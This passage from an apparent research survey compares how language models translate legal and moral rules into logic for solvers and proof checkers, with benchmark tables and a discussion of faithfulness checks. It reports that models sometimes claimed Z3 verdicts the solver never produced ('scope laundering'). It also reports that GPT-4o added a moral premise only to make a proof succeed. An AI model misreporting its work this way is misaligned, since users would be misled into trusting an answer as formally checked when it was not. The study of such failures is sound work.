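Wang and colleagues conclude that translation is the main bottleneck, and the last column supports this conclusion. Z3 reasons correctly from the formulas it receives, so its wrong answers must come from the translation or from a disputed label. Some translations lacked an assumption that the inference needed, and others contained invented ones. For example, one sentence only requires the parties to return materials on request, but its translation added a clause about duties that outlive the agreement. After three rounds of repair, 23.6% of DeepSeek's translations and 28.7% of Llama's were still not usable programs.

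The results in the middle column are weaker than they look. The prompt told the models to run the Z3 solver, but they often reported a verdict that Z3 did not give when the researchers ran the models' programs. This happened in 15.3% of cases for GPT-OSS and 52.5% for Qwen (28.6% without the unusable programs). Wang and colleagues call this "scope laundering", meaning that the model reasons informally but presents its answer as the result of a formal proof. The answer may well be right, but a lawyer who relied on it would be wrong to think that a solver had checked it.

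### Taxes and baggage fees

*DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 tasks about US federal tax, airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and state housing law. A language model is given the rules and the facts of a case, and must work out an amount or choose between two answers. It can answer directly or write a Prolog program that computes the answer. Prolog has no operator for obligation, so a duty to pay tax appears only as a number.

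The researchers tested eleven models on a hard subset. These are the percentages of correct answers for five of them, on 35 tax calculations and 80 baggage fees:

| Model | Tax, direct | Tax, Prolog | Tax, Prolog with examples | Baggage, direct | Baggage, Prolog | Baggage, Prolog with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 33.5 | 44.4 | 15.2 | 37.8 | 18.5 | 90.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.9 | 44.0 | 33.1 | 28.4 | 40.2 | 52.3 |
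| GPT-5.2 | 20.7 | 27.6 | 17.1 | 29.9 | 2.5 | 77.9 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 29.5 | 45.8 | 26.6 | 47.0 | 25.6 | 95.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41.2 | 21.9 | 21.6 | 6.2 | 5.7 | 85.8 |

With so few tasks, the tax figures could easily be off by 15 percentage points. Still, seeing sample programs clearly helped with baggage and did not help with tax. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to Prolog, because the hard subset includes only tasks that o3, GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed at least once when writing Prolog.

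Many of the wrong programs ran without trouble. Dou and colleagues looked at the tasks that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 failed on every attempt. In housing law, more than 90% of the errors came from applying the wrong rule. In tax calculations without sample programs, about half came from misrecording facts such as a person's filing status.

A correct answer doesn't guarantee a correct program either. A language model wrote the benchmark's reference programs. The researchers kept those that ran and gave the known answer, and people checked only a sample. For a yes-or-no question, a program that applies the wrong rule still has a fair chance of giving the known answer.

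Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026), in *DAR*, returned to the same hard tasks but skipped the translation and let models search the text of the law with software tools. On the tax calculations, GPT-5.2 improved from 30% to 60%, while a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B, fell from 34% to 11%. A capable model may reach answers better this way, but the method produces no formula for a prover to check.

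Newer models are much better at translation, at least for clearly written rules. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had models translate US tax forms and their instructions into Lean, a programming language that is also a proof checker, and tested the code on tax returns that accountants had prepared. For the 2025 tax year, GPT-6's first translation got 95% of the returns entirely right, compared with 55% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 52.5% for Claude Opus 5.5. When the models could correct their code using a separate set of worked returns, GPT-6 reached 100%, and the two Claude models reached 92.5% and 95% with the better of two repair methods. Without writing code, the three models got 38% to 40% right, or 48% to 66% with a web search.

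Tax forms, however, are an easy case because officials have already done much of the interpretation by breaking the law into numbered cells and explaining each one to ordinary taxpayers. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) points out that this kind of test covers a single tax year and leaves out transitional rules and changes in the statutes. The test also involves no permissions or broken duties, so it does not show how well GPT-6 would translate the complaints code.

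### Which logic to translate into

The studies so far each fixed the target language in advance. Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026), in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, varied it. They wrote 103 short arguments, 47 of them about bioethics, each with premises, a conclusion and an explanation of how the premises lead to it. GPT-4o or a DeepSeek model translated the argument, and Isabelle checked that the premises and explanation were consistent and tried to prove the conclusion from them. If this failed, the model could revise the explanation up to three times. The table gives the share of arguments for which Isabelle found a proof:

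| Logic | GPT-4o | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| First-order logic | 39.8% | 42.7% |
| SDL (under the name KD) | 77.7% | 76.7% |
| Conditional obligation with ranked worlds | 51.5% | 60.2% |
| Carmo–Jones logic | 74.8% | 61.2% |

First-order logic did best on common-sense arguments and worse on moral ones. It has no obligation operator, so the language model has to supply even basic principles, such as "whatever is obligatory is permitted". This is good evidence that a logic for norms should have such principles built in.

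This result is weaker evidence for SDL, even though SDL came first. Chisholm's puzzle arises when one set of rules needs both factual and deontic detachment. Here each argument stands alone, so a translator can put the obligation operator O wherever that argument requires. It is also harder to write formulas in the other two deontic logics. DeepSeek made syntax errors in 19.4% of cases with the Carmo–Jones logic, compared with 7.8% with SDL, though newer models might narrow that gap.

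The score also counts a proof whether or not the translation is faithful. In one argument, a patient confused by a high fever refuses a simple, life-saving treatment, and the conclusion is that you ought to give it. Only the Carmo–Jones version led to a proof, and only after GPT-4o added to the explanation that the duty to promote wellbeing takes precedence when a refusal is not autonomous. Many people would accept this, but it is a moral premise that the model added because the proof had failed without it.

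### What the checks can catch

If someone uses a model finder to search for a situation in which an undressed, distressed user wants the curtains open, it will find none under the wrong reading of "unless", and the mistake becomes obvious. But someone has to think of running that search, because a consistency check does not detect a consistent formula that means the wrong thing, as the formal versions of Gewirth and Kant showed.

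A prover can prove a formula even if it mistranslates the original statement. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives an example from mathematics, the theorem that certain functions have a highest value. If a translator swaps "there is" and "for all", the formula says only that for every point there is one at least as high. This is trivially true, because every point is as high as itself. A prover accepts the formula at once, although it no longer states the theorem.

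Another check is to translate the formula back into ordinary language and compare the result with the original text. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) notes that no algorithm can decide whether one ordinary text supports another. One can instead formalise the new text and have a prover compare the two formulas. However, *FormalRx* (2026) warns that translating back can hide an error in the formula. A model might well render a → (o ↔ d) as "if asked, the robot should open the curtains unless the user is undressed". That is the original rule, so the wrong formula would seem right.

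Test cases can catch only errors in the code they run. The returns that Han and colleagues used for the final test exercised about 73% of the branches in the tax code, and a mistake in the rest would not have affected the score. They also compared 50 randomly chosen cells of Claude Opus 5.5's code with reference code, for all possible inputs. A proof showed that the two were equivalent in 43 cells. Opus 5.5 had made a mistake in six of the others, and in the last the reference code was wrong, giving some widowed taxpayers a $400,000 benefit instead of $200,000. This is a much stronger check than testing, but it needs a correct formalisation to compare with, which is usually what people are trying to obtain.

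Wang and colleagues propose using the solver to reduce the human work. When a statement does not follow from a contract, the solver would look for the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change the verdict, and a lawyer would decide whether to accept them. In the confidentiality example, the lawyer would only have to say whether the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure.

In law, researchers can sometimes compare a program's verdicts with independent records, as *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* does for the status of small and medium-sized Korean companies. No such records exist for moral rules, so a translation of "be considerate to other road users" can be tested only against what people think about particular cases.
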